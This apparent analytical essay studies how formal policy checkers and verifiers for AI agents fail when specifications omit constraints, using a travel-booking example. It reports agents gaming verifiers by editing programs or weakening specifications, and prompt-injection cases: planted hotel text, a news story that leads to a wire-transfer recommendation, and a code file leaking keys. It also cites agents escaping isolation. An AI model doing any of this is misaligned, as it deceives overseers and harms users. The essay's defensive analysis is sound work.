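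Yu and colleagues wrote a separate set of reference rules by hand, 16 for airline and 11 for retail, to avoid scoring the checker with its own rules. They used this set to count violations among the calls that change something, such as bookings and cancellations. With the checker, the share of these calls that broke a reference rule fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% in retail.

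This is better evidence than a self-graded zero, but the reference rules can have the same faults as the compiled ones. Both sets included the same mistaken rule about basic economy, so comparing them could not reveal the error. A language model that read the full policy found it, but also made many mistakes.

Missing reference rules also make the checker look better than it is. The checker let through violations of the retail set's original nine rules in only 3.3% of calls. An audit then found that the rule set lacked two requirements, one limiting where a refund may go and one barring customers from exchanging an item for the same item. After the researchers added a rule for each, the rate for the same recorded calls rose to 6.9%.

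Formal rules can also leave out part of a policy sentence. The airline policy requires the agent to list an action's details and then get an explicit "yes" from the customer. The reference rules check for the "yes" but not the list, because the researchers had no way to check the list automatically. An agent can therefore satisfy the rule by getting a "yes" without listing the details, which the policy was presumably written to prevent.

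### VeriSafe Agent: the instruction as the specification

A company policy doesn't tell an agent which trip a particular traveler wants. VeriSafe Agent gets closer to that question because its rules come from the user's instruction. In Lee and colleagues' running example, a user wants a table at restaurant R before 7 p.m. and wants the agent to do nothing if the restaurant isn't available. The condition for pressing the reservation button becomes

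$$\text{name} = R \;\land\; \text{date} = \text{today} \;\land\; \text{time} < 19{:}00 \;\land\; \text{available} = \text{true} \;\rightarrow\; \text{Reserve}$$

A language model writes these rules using only building blocks that the app's developer has defined. For instance, the developer declares that a restaurant has a name, and adds code that reports, before a tap on the search button takes effect, what the tap would change. If the agent is about to reserve at restaurant S, the software compares the names and blocks the reservation.

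To catch mistranslations, a program checks the rules' syntax. Language models then restate the rules in English and compare the restatement with the instruction, much as in claimcheck.

Even in this short example, the rules leave so much open that a table for one at 11 in the morning would satisfy them. The user didn't mention a date, so "today" is a guess, though a sensible one. She also didn't say how many people are coming, and the rules don't set a number.

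Another rule covers the case where the restaurant is full. It treats the task as complete if the agent finds a time before 7 p.m. that isn't available. Read literally, this lets the agent stop when the 6 p.m. slot is taken, even if a table is free at 5:30. The user would surely want the agent to stop only if every suitable time is taken. The rule language compares one observed value at a time with a constant, so it has no obvious way to express "every".

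The developer's choices limit what any user can ask for. In the example, the restaurant state has only one field, the name. If the user asks for somewhere quiet, the language model has nothing to build a rule from, so it can only ignore the request or force it into a field with another meaning. Lee and colleagues warn developers that states that are too coarse leave loopholes, while very detailed ones lead to false alarms. They recommend starting with detailed states.

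Two other features of VeriSafe Agent weaken its guarantee. It enforces its rules only for critical actions, such as making the reservation, and relies on the agent to mark which actions are critical. For other actions, it gives a warning but allows the action if the agent tries it again. An agent that failed to mark a payment as critical could therefore get past the rules by repeating it. VeriSafe Agent also compares names and dates using a statistical measure of similarity, so "Jan 01" matches "January 1st", but two restaurants with similar names might match as well.

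Lee and colleagues tested the system on 300 instructions for 18 phone apps, with GPT-4o as the translator. In half of the cases, the agent's recorded actions matched the instruction. In the other half, the researchers changed a detail of the instruction so that the actions no longer matched, for example by replacing "top-selling books" with "newly released books". The system judged between 94.3% and 98.3% of the cases correctly. The higher figure assumes that it already has a list of relevant states from earlier tasks.

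Every error in this test therefore contradicts something in the instruction. The test has no cases in which the agent does everything the user asked but the user dislikes the result. For the traveler who typed only her budget, a perfect version of VeriSafe Agent would approve the hotel rated 2.1.

### VeriGuard: a proof about the policy's own code

Miculicich and colleagues offer something closer to a traditional proof of software. A language model receives a security request in plain English and writes a policy function, a short program that decides whether an action may go ahead. It also writes conditions for the function. A verifier called Nagini then tries to prove

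$$\{P\}\; p \;\{Q\}$$

which means that if $P$ is true before the function $p$ runs, $Q$ will be true afterwards.

Suppose a company asks for a policy against hotels rated below 4. The function would take a rating $r$ and return "allow" or "deny", and $Q$ would require $r \ge 4$ whenever it returns "allow". Nagini could prove this for every possible rating. When the agent tries to book a hotel, another language model reads the agent's data and fills in $r$. If the hotel is rated 2.1 but the model copies 4.3 from another hotel on the page, the function will allow the booking. The proof is still valid, since it covers only what the function does with the number it receives.

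The function and its conditions also come from the same request, so a requirement missing from the request will probably be missing from both. If a proof fails, the language model may revise either one, so it could make the proof succeed by weakening $Q$. Automatically generated tests make this less likely, but a language model writes those tests too.

VeriGuard includes a step that the other three systems lack. Before the proof, a language model looks for ambiguities and hidden assumptions in the draft policy, and the user can answer its questions, which can reveal an omission. If no user is available, however, the system picks the most plausible interpretation and continues.

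Other systems combine features of these designs. According to *Soteria*, Agent-C checks rules about the order of calls and the flow of data while the agent works, but doesn't verify a plan in advance. According to Yu and colleagues, Winston and colleagues translate rules about tools into constraints for an SMT solver, with human guidance, and run the solver on every call.

### What can a solver find in the rules themselves?

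A policy with dozens of rules can contain mistakes that nobody would notice by reading the rules one at a time. Automatic analysis is good at finding these mistakes. An invented company policy for flights, for example, has rules about the price $f$ in dollars, the number of stops $n$ and the connection length $c$ in minutes. If one rule permits a flight and another forbids it, the flight is forbidden.

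| Rule | Applies when |
|---|---|
| Permit cheap flights | $f \le 350$ |
| Forbid short connections | $n > 0 \land c < 60$ |
| Forbid expensive flights | $f > 400$ |
| Permit with a manager's approval | $f > 450 \land \text{approved}$ |

Conflict analysis asks whether a permission and a ban can apply to the same flight. For cheap flights and short connections, the solver looks for values that satisfy

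$$f \le 350 \;\land\; n > 0 \;\land\; c < 60$$

and returns "sat". One example is R1 from the earlier table, which costs 190 dollars and has a 35-minute connection. This conflict is harmless, since the company does want to ban such flights. It would be a problem if the company had meant the permission to be unconditional.

Reachability analysis checks whether a rule can ever affect a decision. The rule about a manager's approval can't, because it applies only to flights above 450 dollars and the policy already bans every flight above 400. The solver can show that the approval rule has no effect, although the person who wrote it surely expected it to have one.

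Coverage analysis looks for cases that no rule mentions. No rule here permits or forbids a nonstop flight for $375, so the checker applies its default, which may not be what the company intended.

FORGE, described by Yu and colleagues, translates policies into the logic language Datalog and can look for contradictions, redundant rules and rules that apply only under certain conditions. Another project translates instructions for agents into the policy language Cedar, whose analyzer detects conflicting policies and policies that have no effect. NOMOS mostly checks one rule at a time, so it can miss a deadlock between two rules. If each rule blocks the tool that the other requires, both rules pass the checks and the agent can use neither tool.

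A rule can also be satisfiable and free of contradictions but still make no sense. For example, a telecom policy tells the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler turned this into a ban on payment requests while a bill is overdue, the only time the agent should send them. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying recorded conversations in which an agent without the checker had completed its task. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in them.

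These analyses can also miss a requirement that nobody wrote as a rule. They report no problem with R2, the route through the city under a do-not-travel advisory, because it is cheap, its connection lasts 90 minutes and no rule mentions advisories.

"Coverage" can also mean how much of the written policy has a formal counterpart, which is closer to the problem. *Soteria* checked this by hand, and FORGE also compares its rules with the clauses they came from. These comparisons can reveal a sentence that somebody forgot to formalize. But *Soteria*'s check covers only rules about actions that change something and that can be enforced from the record of tool calls. No comparison of this kind can find a requirement that the written policy omits.

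### Obeying the rules and finishing the task

An agent that never does anything breaks few rules, so *Soteria* counts a task as a success only if it meets two criteria, utility and conformance. Utility means the task ends with the intended result, such as cancelling the right reservation. Conformance means every call satisfied its tool's precondition and the whole record satisfied the policy formulas.

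The tests covered 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long office and computer tasks. The table shows results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four models tested.

| Benchmark | Completed without a checker | Completed without a checker and without a violation | Completed with Soteria, no violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
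| Retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

On the airline and retail tasks, the checker helped the agent finish its work. In retail, Opus without a checker often gathered all the information it needed and then handed the customer to a human instead of making the change. The plan specified which change to make and when. Much of the improvement therefore comes from having a good plan, and providing such a plan in other ways might help too.

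The results differ on Toolathlon, where Opus completed fewer tasks with *Soteria* than without it, but completed more without a violation. Agents with full conformance there had success rates between 9.3% and 18.6%, depending on the model. With a rival checker, AgentSpec, GPT-5.4-mini had no violations in 93.0% of the tasks. It completed only one task (2.3%), and committed a violation in that one. A high violation-free rate therefore doesn't show that an agent completes its tasks.

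Most of these figures come from a single run. When the researchers repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini and a smaller budget for repairing plans, *Soteria* succeeded on 50.8% of tasks and AgentSpec on 48.0%, a difference well within the noise. *Soteria*'s conformance was 100% in every run, while AgentSpec's averaged 91.2%. So the evidence is stronger for better compliance than for better task completion.

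Yu and colleagues report a similar combined measure, safe completion. With the checker, it rose from 32.4% to 47.6% on airline tasks and from 41.0% to 47.8% on retail tasks. Airline calls that changed something fell from 353 to 116, so the checker worked partly by stopping the agent from acting. That was mostly good, since two thirds of the original calls had broken a rule.

The retail gain depends on whether the policy lets a customer approve two changes with a single "yes". The researchers read it more strictly and count the second change as a violation. Under the looser reading, safe completion without the checker was already 47.1%, so the gain nearly disappears. The policy's wording supports the stricter reading, but many customers would probably find a second request for confirmation annoying.

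A simple rule can also block much of the work that users want done. For AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces for testing agents, Yu and colleagues wrote security policies that mostly let the agent act only on people, channels and addresses that the user has named. In the Slack tasks, the agent often has to find these itself, for instance to summarize an article that a colleague posted. Even with no attacker present, the policies cut the share of Slack tasks completed from 90.5% to 14.3%.

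The travel policy in the same tests similarly lets the agent reserve a hotel only if the user has named it. The checker would stop an agent that chose H1 by itself, which would at least give the traveler a chance to see the name. If she then typed "book H1", the checker would allow the booking, because the rule doesn't cover the hotel's rating.

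## Do optimization and attackers make missing constraints more harmful?

A missing constraint harms the user only if the agent ends up with an outcome that the constraint would have excluded. How likely that is depends on how the outcome is chosen from the set $S$ that the specification allows. A solver may return the first outcome it finds. An optimizer searches for the one with the best score, such as the lowest price, and an attacker looks for one that serves their own purposes.

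### Three ways to pick from the same set

*Verus-SpecGym* (2026), which tests how well language models turn programming problems into formal specifications, includes an example of a specification that is too wide. The task requires pairs of whole numbers with no common factor above 1. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a condition that rules out only pairs of even numbers, so it accepts 3 and 6, which share the factor 3.

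If the two numbers must also be different and greater than 1, the chance of getting a wrong pair depends a lot on how they are chosen.

| What picks the pair | Chance that the pair is wrong |
|---|---|
| Arbitrary choice among large numbers | About 19% |
| An optimizer that minimizes the difference between the numbers | 0% |
| An optimizer that minimizes the remainder when the smaller divides the larger | 100% |
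| Someone hostile | 100% |

Three quarters of pairs of large random numbers pass the condition, but only about 61% of all pairs have no common factor, which gives the 19% (1 − 0.61/0.75 ≈ 0.19). The first optimizer always picks consecutive numbers, such as 8 and 9, which never share a factor. The second picks pairs with remainder 0, in which the smaller number is a common factor.

For an arbitrary choice, the number of bad outcomes in $S$ matters. For an optimizer, it matters whether the bad outcomes score well, and an attacker needs only one bad outcome that he can reach. Someone who removed 99% of the bad outcomes from $S$ would make an arbitrary choice much safer but might not slow an attacker down at all. (A solver's first solution isn't a random draw either, so the 19% is only a rough guide to what it would return.)

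### Why the lowest price tends to come with hidden faults

Price is the most common thing to optimize in travel, and an agent that minimizes it usually behaves like the second optimizer. Quiet rooms and safe locations cost hotels money, and hotels pass some of that cost on to guests. If the specification doesn't mention a quality that costs money, the cheapest hotel that meets the specification will probably have little of that quality.

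The size of the effect depends on how closely price follows quality, and on how many options there are. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between them, and let $m_n$ be how far the cheapest of $n$ hotels typically lies below the average price, in standard deviations. If price and quality both follow bell curves, the expected quality of the cheapest hotel is

$$-\rho\, m_n$$

standard deviations from the average. For a moderate correlation of 0.5, this gives the following results.

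| Admitted hotels | $m_n$ | Expected quality of the cheapest | Share of hotels that are worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | −0.77 | 22% |
| 100 | 2.51 | −1.25 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | −1.62 | 5% |

An agent that searches more hotels therefore finds lower prices and, on average, worse hotels, even though the traveler would normally consider a wider search an improvement. Real prices don't follow bell curves exactly, and a discount can make a good hotel the cheapest one. But a wider search still leads to worse hotels on average as long as better hotels tend to cost more.

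### The theorem about omitted attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a stronger result for a simplified world. The world has $L$ attributes, and the user always prefers more of each. Each attribute $i$ has a minimum value $b_i$. The attributes also share a limited resource, such as money, which the model expresses as

$$C(s) \le 0$$

where $s$ lists the values of all the attributes and $C$ increases with every one of them. The user's real utility $U(s)$ depends on all $L$ attributes. She gives the agent a proxy, which is a score that depends on only some of them, and the agent pushes the proxy as high as it can go.

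Their first theorem is that if this process settles at some final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum there. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to increase an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the proxy's value, so the process couldn't have settled.

A calculation with two attributes shows how this can hurt the user. Let $x$ be the money she saves and $y$ the quality of her hotel, both in arbitrary units. She cares about $x + y$, but the proxy is $x$ alone. Each extra unit of either attribute uses twice as much of the resource as the one before:

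$$2^x + 2^y \le 16$$

As the agent raises $x$, it has to move down this table.

| Saving $x$ | Quality $y$ | Real utility $x + y$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 3.9 | 0 | 3.9 |
| just under 4 | −10 | about −6 |
| just under 4 | −100 | about −96 |

Optimization helps the user at first, because savings are scarce and quality is plentiful. After the second row it hurts her, even though the proxy still rises at every step. The saving can never reach 4, so the agent gives up more and more quality to increase it only slightly.

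The second theorem shows that the loss can be arbitrarily large when two conditions hold. First, for every utility level $u$, the feasible states with utility at least $u$ form a compact set. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad for the user. Second, at least one missing attribute has a low enough minimum. In the example, a minimum of −10 lets her utility fall to about −6, while a minimum of 0 would stop the fall at 3.9.

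For a traveler, the second condition separates annoying omissions from dangerous ones. An optimizer that ignores comfort does limited harm because a hotel can only be so uncomfortable. One that ignores personal safety can do much more harm because safety has a much lower minimum. A constraint such as "rating at least 4" raises the minimum for one attribute, and the first theorem then predicts that an optimizer that minimizes price will choose a hotel rated at or near 4.

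### When the theorem doesn't apply

The proof fails if the missing quality adds nothing to the price. If a room facing the courtyard and a room facing the street have the same price, the agent saves no money by choosing the noisier street room, so its choice is arbitrary with respect to noise. Cheaper options are even more likely to satisfy some unstated wishes. A shorter taxi ride is usually cheaper and more pleasant, so minimizing the price protects a traveler who forgot to rule out long rides.

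The theorem also assumes that the agent optimizes without limit and that the proxy never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the user does better if either the agent or the user behaves differently.

- If the agent keeps all the missing attributes at their initial values, a suitable proxy rises only when real utility rises. This resembles a frame condition. It works well for files on a disk, but a trip that nobody has booked yet has no initial hotel quality to preserve.
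- If the user can revise the proxy often enough, she can stop the agent at the second row of the table or tell it to improve quality instead. The guarantee requires an agent that never wastes resources. Against an agent that might destroy a lot of quality for a tiny saving, her best worst-case strategy is to switch it off immediately.

Reviewers for the 2020 machine-learning conference NeurIPS questioned whether the paper's result applies to real settings and found the conditions hard to interpret. One reviewer's rough summary of the theorem was that an optimal agent does arbitrarily badly if the space contains an arbitrarily bad area. The mechanism is more useful than this summary, which sounds almost obvious. It helps predict that an optimizer will exploit omissions where a worse value frees up something that the objective rewards.

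### Agents that optimize for passing the check

An agent's objective can also be to pass the verifier. *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents behave in that case. The agents received Dafny programs with specifications and had to add annotations, which are hints that Dafny's verifier needs to complete a proof, such as facts that stay true each time a loop repeats. The agents were not supposed to change the program itself, but sometimes they did. In earlier work that *SEVerA* cites, agents altered the initial values of variables. The verifier then correctly proved something about the altered program instead of the original.

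To detect this, they compared the structure of the program before and after, ignoring annotations. The table shows the share of programs that passed the verifier and the share that passed both checks. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model.

| Benchmark | Method | Verified | Verified and unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalDafny | Language model alone | 76.8% | 73.7% |
| | Hand-built agent | 87.9% | 86.9% |
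| | Automated search, no constraint | 88.9% | 84.8% |
| | SEVerA | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| DafnyBench | Language model alone | 71.1% | 68.7% |
| | Hand-built agent | 84.0% | 81.6% |
| | Automated search, no constraint | 84.8% | 79.2% |
| | SEVerA | 89.1% | 89.1% |

In the automated search, a language model writes many candidate agents and the system keeps the best one. This search beat the hand-built agent on both benchmarks when programs only had to pass the verifier, but scored lower than it on both when they also had to pass the second check. The differences on HumanEvalDafny could be noise, because a percentage point there is only about one program. DafnyBench has about 700 test programs, and the second check lowered the search's score there by 5.6 points, compared with 2.4 points for each of the other two unconstrained methods.

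SEVerA runs the same search but makes "leave the program unchanged" a hard constraint. If a language model's output violates the constraint, the system tries again and eventually falls back on an output it has already proved acceptable. This design rules out violations but doesn't guarantee a higher success rate, so the higher rate suggests that the constraint also helped the search find better agents.

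In another of their experiments, optimization reduced violations of unstated rules. They ran the search on the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench with a small model, Qwen3-8B, without giving the planner the company's formal policy. The share of conversations with a policy violation fell from 68.4% to 25.5% in airline tasks and from 76.3% to 10.3% in retail tasks. The search optimized for resolving the customer's request, and an agent that follows the policy probably resolves requests more often.

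*Beyond Compilation* (2026) measured a gap like the one in the Dafny experiment when an agent translated 227 mathematical statements into the formal language Lean, using the compiler's error messages to revise its output. Of the final translations, 87.2% compiled, but only 57.7% had the right meaning. This gap of 29.5 points was larger than the gaps of seven systems that translated each statement in one attempt, which ranged from 1.3 to 21.2 points. One faulty translation dropped the requirement that certain matrices have an inverse, which made the theorem false. Compiling was therefore weaker evidence of a correct translation for the agent than for the other systems, although the agent didn't necessarily produce fewer correct translations.

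A specification can be weak without an agent gaming its reward. *Re:Form* (2025), which trains language models to write Dafny specifications, examined 115 failures. In 60 of them the specification was weaker than it should have been, but only 4 specifications were trivial. The researchers conclude that outright cheating is rare. That seems right, although a slightly weak specification is easier to prove, so training could favor one without this being obvious.

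Training can make the problem worse because a model gets many chances to discover what the verifier accepts. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe ways a model can succeed by "changing the question", such as weakening the required result until it is trivially true. They compare every submitted specification with the original and set the rewards so that the model never gains by changing it. A verified program with an altered specification scores between −1 and 0, a partial proof of the original specification scores between 0 and 1, and a complete proof of it scores at least 2.

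This protects the specification from the agent, but it can't add a constraint that the original lacks. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) contains a specification for convolution, an operation that combines two lists of numbers into a third. It constrains only the length of the result. A program that returns the right number of zeros satisfies it, and no comparison with the original specification would reveal the omission.

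### When someone hostile does the choosing

Gaps in the specification of verified software can stay harmless for years because a programmer who wants the software to work is unlikely to write an incorrect program that passes verification, but an attacker would look for one deliberately. *DafnyCert* (2026) reports that the tool IronSpec found ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems, and that each bug allowed an incorrect program to verify.

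*VeriScale* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much more a deliberate search finds. It expands a benchmark that tests specifications with about 13 wrong outputs per task. A language model wrote programs designed to produce wrong outputs that existing specifications would accept. With these outputs added, GPT-5.5's score for writing specifications fell from 68.78% to 44.44%. Part of the drop may come from quantity, since the new benchmark has over 1,100 wrong outputs per task and many more tests of other kinds. But the attacks targeted specifications by older models, so attacks on GPT-5.5's own specifications would probably find more.

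An attacker can exploit a missing constraint without access to the specification by planting text where the agent will read it. Suppose a hotel's description urges AI assistants to prefer that hotel. The agent books it, and the price and dates satisfy every constraint. The proof that the booking meets the specification is still valid, because it doesn't depend on why the agent chose that hotel. In the nine-trip example, the owner of the hotel rated 2.1 could win the booking this way without breaking the traveler's only rule.

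*The Missing Layer* (Kumar and Jha, 2026) describes a more serious scenario at an invented financial firm. An assistant reads news and drafts emails, which a manager reviews before sending. An attacker plants an instruction in a news story, and the assistant adds a recommendation to its draft that the client wire money to an account. The busy manager sends it. The assistant uses only the one tool it is allowed to use. Kumar and Jha argue that the firm needed a rule that news may inform a summary but may not lead to recommendations. They also argue that software could enforce this rule, which is probably too optimistic, since deciding whether a sentence recommends something takes judgment.

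*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a similar case in a real product, where text planted in a code file could make the coding agent Claude Code leak secret keys. The agent needed human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but the list of commands exempt from approval mistakenly included a network command that could also send data there.

The agent itself may also be hostile. The same position paper treats the language model as untrusted, and cites a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of their isolation during internal evaluations and compromised systems at Hugging Face. The checker's task is much the same whether an attacker, a model error or a badly chosen objective leads to a forbidden call.

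### Which harms a policy limits

This indifference to causes is the main strength of a policy. If $D(x)$ is the damage that outcome $x$ does to the user, the worst an attacker can achieve is

$$\max_{x \in S} D(x)$$

Adding a constraint can only shrink $S$, so it cannot raise this maximum as long as some outcome remains. Every correct constraint therefore either helps against an attacker or changes nothing. An optimizer, however, can choose a worse trip after a correct constraint is added, as it did when the rule about connections led it to route the traveler through the city under an advisory.

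Suppose a policy caps each trip at 600 dollars and lets the agent send passport details only to airlines on a list. Both limits hold if every call goes through the checker and the checker has the right facts.

| Possible harm | Does the policy prevent it? |
|---|---|
| A single trip for 900 dollars | Yes, whatever text the agent has read |
| Passport details sent to an unlisted company | Yes |
| A bad hotel within the budget | No, the hotel is a permitted choice |
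| Ten unwanted trips at 600 dollars each | No, the cap applies to each trip separately |
| False information in the agent's reply | No, the reply isn't a tool call |
| No trip at all, because planted text told the agent to stop | No, the policy only forbids actions |

Attackers also make it less safe to assume that the data behind a constraint is accurate. A constraint on hotel ratings relies on a number from the booking site, which a dishonest hotel can raise by buying fake reviews. The solver would then correctly prove that the agent chose a hotel with a recorded rating of at least 4. The price cap is harder to cheat if the checker reads the amount from the payment request, because that is what the traveler will pay.

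## How should a policy be written if it will always leave something out?

Kumar and Jha give a short travel-booking policy as one example of how to constrain an agent. They use an invented syntax, but the rules are roughly what a careful engineer might write first. The table applies each of the policy's four main parts to the traveler with 600 dollars.

| Part | What it requires | The hotel rated 2.1 | The route through the city under an advisory |
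|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | The agent may search, read her calendar, book flights and hotels, and charge her card | Permitted | Permitted |
| Spending | The charges in a session stay within her budget | Permitted, since R1 with H1 costs 310 dollars | Permitted, since R2 with H2 costs 480 dollars |
| Confirmation | She confirms any charge above a threshold within 60 seconds | Stopped only if she notices the rating | Stopped only if she knows about the advisory |
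| Privacy | Searches leave out her full name, email address and passport number | No effect | No effect |

Kumar and Jha acknowledge in the policy that search results may contain planted text meant to change what the agent books. They promise only that the spending and confirmation rules will hold anyway. They also count it among the policies that directly address alignment, which seems generous because the policy doesn't check the hotel.

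The confirmation rule can even work against her. With a threshold of 200 dollars, R1 with H1 produces charges of 190 and 120 dollars, and neither needs her approval. R3 with H2, the only trip she would accept, produces charges of 340 and 220 dollars, and both do. The agent would ask her twice about the good trip and book the bad one without a word. (Another line of the policy requires confirmation for every charge, so much depends on which line takes precedence.)

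A policy's author can't foresee every requirement, but several design choices reduce the harm when one is missing.

### Block whatever no rule permits

A list of capabilities is most useful under default deny, where the checker blocks every action unless some rule permits it. Cedar, a policy language developed at Amazon, works this way. If a "forbid" rule applies to a request, Cedar denies it. If none applies but a "permit" rule does, Cedar allows it. If no rule applies, Cedar denies it. With $P$ for the requests that some permit covers, $F$ for those that some forbid covers, and $A$ for all possible requests, the two possible designs are

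$$\text{default deny: } P \setminus F \qquad\qquad \text{default allow: } A \setminus F$$

When a policy allows actions by default, forgetting a rule lets the agent do things it shouldn't. Under default deny, the agent is instead blocked from doing something it should be able to do when the author forgets a permit, and users notice that sooner. Default deny also prevents the agent from submitting a credit-card application even if the author never thought about one.

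The drawback is that the agent can't do useful things that the author didn't foresee. If the airline cancels the traveler's flight at midnight, an agent without permission to change bookings has to leave her stranded, even if other flights have seats.

Default deny also doesn't block the hotel rated 2.1, because the agent is supposed to book a hotel. If the policy permits any hotel booking under a price cap, it permits H1, because a permit doesn't restrict details its author didn't mention.

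*Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, includes a sample policy for a retailer that has the same weakness. The policy is written for a gateway that blocks all tool calls by default. It permits a bulk discount for platinum customers who order at least 50 items, unless the order includes limited editions or seasonal specials. If the retailer introduces another kind of product that it doesn't want to discount, the agent can discount it until somebody updates the list of exceptions.

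A policy author can write narrower permits. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in 2025, lets a user sign constraints in advance so that an agent can buy something in her absence. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* has two kinds of constraint on the purchase: a list of allowed merchants and a list of acceptable items, identified by product number. If the traveler signs a list that contains only H2, the agent can't book a room in H1. But then she has already chosen the hotel, which she wanted the agent to do.

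### Treat missing information as a failure

In Cedar, "forbid hotels rated below 4" and "permit only hotels rated at least 4" have different results for a hotel with no rating, even though they sound like the same rule. Reading a missing field causes an error, and Cedar skips any rule that causes an error.

| Policy | Rated 4.3 | Rated 2.1 | No rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit all hotels, but forbid those rated below 4 | Allowed | Denied | Allowed |
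| Permit only hotels rated at least 4 | Allowed | Denied | Denied |

The missing rating disables the only safeguard in the first policy, so nothing blocks the booking. The second policy allows the agent to book only if it has evidence that the hotel is good enough. Without a rating, that permission does not apply, and the booking is denied by default.

This mistake is easy to make. In One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023), an engineer's blog post, a policy permits all connections but forbids those to an administrators' endpoint unless they come through the administrators' network. The software sets a field to "true" for connections through that network and omits the field for all others. The forbid rule therefore fails on exactly the connections it should stop. The engineer suggests checking that the field exists before reading it.

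Cedar's designers considered denying every request that causes an error in any rule, but decided against it because adding one faulty rule to an application with 100 working ones might make it refuse everything. Their choice is reasonable for a company's main software, which can also read Cedar's error report and overrule the decision. For a travel agent, denying is probably better, since an unnecessary delay usually does less harm than a bad booking.

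A solver needs the same care. If a hotel has no rating and the planner leaves $r$ as a free variable, the solver may simply set it to 4 and return "sat". A safer constraint includes a second variable, $k$, which is true only if the database contains a rating:

$$k \,\land\, r \ge 4$$

However, a missing value sometimes means that the question doesn't apply. The earlier rule for a flight with $n$ stops and a connection of $c$ minutes therefore keeps its exception for nonstop flights and gains a variable $k_c$, which is true if the connection time is known:

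$$n = 0 \;\lor\; (k_c \,\land\, c \ge 60)$$

Positive requirements also exclude some good options. A hotel that opened last month may have no reviews, so no agent following this policy would book it or give it a chance to earn any.

This is usually worth accepting for safety. The rule for a route should require a known advisory status for every stop and treat an unavailable advisory service as a failure. The status should also be recent. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that a check can certify only what is knowable when it runs. In their example, a care robot's plan to visit three rooms satisfies the policy before the robot sets out, but staff have closed one room for a clinical procedure. They propose a second check that compares the current state of the world with a set of certified conditions,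 and restricts the plan or hands over to a person if the state falls outside those conditions.

They conclude that safe agents need three separately certified layers. The third concerns physical motion and has no obvious counterpart in booking a hotel, but their point about timing carries over. A government can issue an advisory between a trip's approval and payment, or between payment and departure, so one check at the planning stage isn't enough.

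### Limit the loss

The rules so far try to exclude bad outcomes by anticipating what makes them bad. A spending cap instead limits the traveler's loss to, say, 600 dollars, whether the money goes on a noisy hotel, a fake hotel or a hotel in the wrong country.

The details decide how much a cap is worth. Kumar and Jha add up the charges in one session, so an agent that starts a new session might get a new budget. A hotel that takes payment on arrival might also escape the total, depending on what counts as a committed charge. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines a running budget that covers every payment made under the same signed authorization. A new payment $a$ is allowed only if

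$$a + a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_m \le B$$

where $a_1$ to $a_m$ are the earlier payments and $B$ is the budget. With $B = 600$, this prevents the ten separate trips at 600 dollars each that a cap on single trips would permit. The definition has no step for subtracting refunds, however. If the agent cancels a 220-dollar hotel and gets the money back, those 220 dollars still count against the budget.

AP2 can also limit how often the agent pays, whom it pays and when. The AP2 document *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends that a signed authorization expire as soon as the task allows. A short expiry leaves less time for circumstances to change between the traveler's signature and the purchase.

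Even a price cap can be mistranslated. AP2 defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, but the example next to the definition is 100.50, which looks like dollars. If an agent wrote 60000 to mean 600 dollars and the payment company's software read it as dollars, the cap would be 60,000 dollars.

None of AP2's eight payment constraints or two purchase constraints tests quality or safety. One example request in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* is for two concert tickets near the main stage, for at most 1,000 dollars, as soon as they become available. AP2 has a constraint type for the price, but the policy would have to express "near the main stage" as a list of acceptable tickets, which may not have product numbers yet.

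Developers can add new constraint types to AP2 by defining the fields and the method of evaluation, so they could create one for hotel ratings. But the merchant checks the constraints on the purchase. A booking site would then test hotels against ratings that it publishes itself, and it would earn money only if a hotel passed.

Refundable bookings reduce the loss further. A sample message in the AP2 documentation has a field that requires a purchase to be refundable, although none of the ten constraint types above does. If H2 charges 10% more for a refundable room, two nights cost $242 instead of $220. The refundable room is cheaper on average if the traveler has more than a 1 in 11 chance of cancelling in time.

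The order of bookings matters too. If the hotel is refundable and the flight isn't, the agent should book the hotel first. If the last seat sells before the agent can book the flight, it can cancel the hotel. If it books the flight first, she might be left with a nonrefundable ticket to a city where every acceptable hotel is full.

These limits have two weaknesses. A refund helps only if she discovers the problem before the deadline, and most people don't learn about the nightclub downstairs until their first night. Money also can't undo harms such as injury or detention on R2, so the policy still needs explicit safety rules.

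Frame conditions limit other kinds of loss. For a trip, the policy should list what the agent may change: one flight reservation, one hotel reservation and the card balance. Her other reservations, saved cards and calendar should stay as they are. Kumar and Jha partly achieve this by giving the agent read-only access to the calendar. The checker can't detect a side effect inside a tool, such as a booking site that signs her up for a paid membership, unless the tool's description or the price reveals it.

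### Supply defaults for what travelers don't mention

The traveler typed only her budget, but her other three requirements are common enough that somebody could have written them in advance. A set of travel defaults might require a hotel rating of at least 4, an hour for connections and no stops under a do-not-travel advisory. With these defaults, the same request leads to R3 with H2 instead of R1 with H1.

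The student who would take any trip within the budget would also get R3 with H2, and would pay 560 dollars instead of 310. Users therefore need an easy way to change the defaults. The user, not the agent, has to make the change, because planted text could otherwise lead the agent to switch off the advisory rule.

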